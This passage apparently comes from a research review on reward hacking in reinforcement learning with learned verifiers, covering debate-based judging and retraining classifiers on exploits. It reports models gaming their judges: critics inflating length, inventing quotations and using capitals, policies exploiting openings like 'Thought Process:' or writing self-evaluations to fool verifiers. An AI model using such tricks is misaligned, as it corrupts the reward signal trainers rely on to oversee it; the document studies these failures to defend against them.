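With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training with an exact check. The stability is more useful than the small gain of about two points over the baseline, because a trainer without reference answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

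When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, adding a rebuttal from the solver kept it more reliable than a single critique did. The rebuttal did not help the standard judge.

The critic can also hack the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every prompt, so the researchers limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. The critic learned to attack even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. With the weaker judge, it invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis. Kenton and colleagues think debate training is likely to lead to judge hacking unless such limits are in place. They cite a similar study by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but hacking got worse.

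Debate helps when the critic points out a real flaw, because the judge can then distinguish the flawed solution from a sound one that it would otherwise score the same. Debate also counters some of the solver's presentation tricks, but it makes the verdict depend on the critic's presentation too. If the critic misses a flaw or can't persuade the judge of it, the error remains. In a separate experiment, a critic rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly.

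### Retraining the verifier on the latest exploits

Another option is to keep improving the classifier while the policy trains. The trainer collects responses that fooled the classifier, labels them as wrong, retrains the classifier on them and continues. Adding examples of known attacks to the classifier's training data before the policy trains has worked, as with Li and colleagues' judge and Master-RM. None of the studies described here tested repeated retraining during an RLVR run.

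Each round of retraining can teach the classifier to distinguish the policy's current exploit from correct answers. But the policy then trains against the new classifier, and the remaining errors become its best source of undeserved reward. Whether this process converges depends on how many errors the policy can still reach and how well each repair covers similar ones. If the classifier learns only to reject "Thought Process:", the policy can switch to another opening. If the classifier forgets old exploits as it learns new ones, the policy can return to them, so the trainer should keep earlier examples in the training set.

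Retraining the classifier every 200 steps could also be too late, because hacking began within 100 steps in some of the runs with injected biases. If the policy has already collapsed into empty answers, a repaired yes/no verifier rejects every answer in the group and the policy learns nothing. The trainer would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

The new labels must also come from a source other than the classifier, or it will learn to repeat its own mistakes. People, exact checks or audits can supply better labels, at the cost discussed in the previous section. Too many examples of wrong answers could make the classifier reject correct answers that look similar, such as very short solutions.

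Debate offers the closest evidence on whether a verifier should keep learning. The critic and the judge together decide the reward, and the critic changes throughout the run. When Kenton and colleagues froze the critic, the results were no better than the baseline. They also paired solvers and critics from different points in training and found no clear sign that the two were cycling through the same strategies. However, their critic learned to win arguments rather than learning from correct labels, so these results support retraining a classifier only indirectly. They expect debate to cope with more capable policies better than updating the reward model would, but they did not compare the two.

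Retraining the classifier also doesn't add a missing criterion. That requires changing the rubric during training. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work on this. In one example, He and colleagues proposed adding criteria against known hacks after models had written long self-evaluations to fool the verifier. Someone still has to notice new behaviour and decide that it is unwanted, which is difficult if they see only a rising rubric score.
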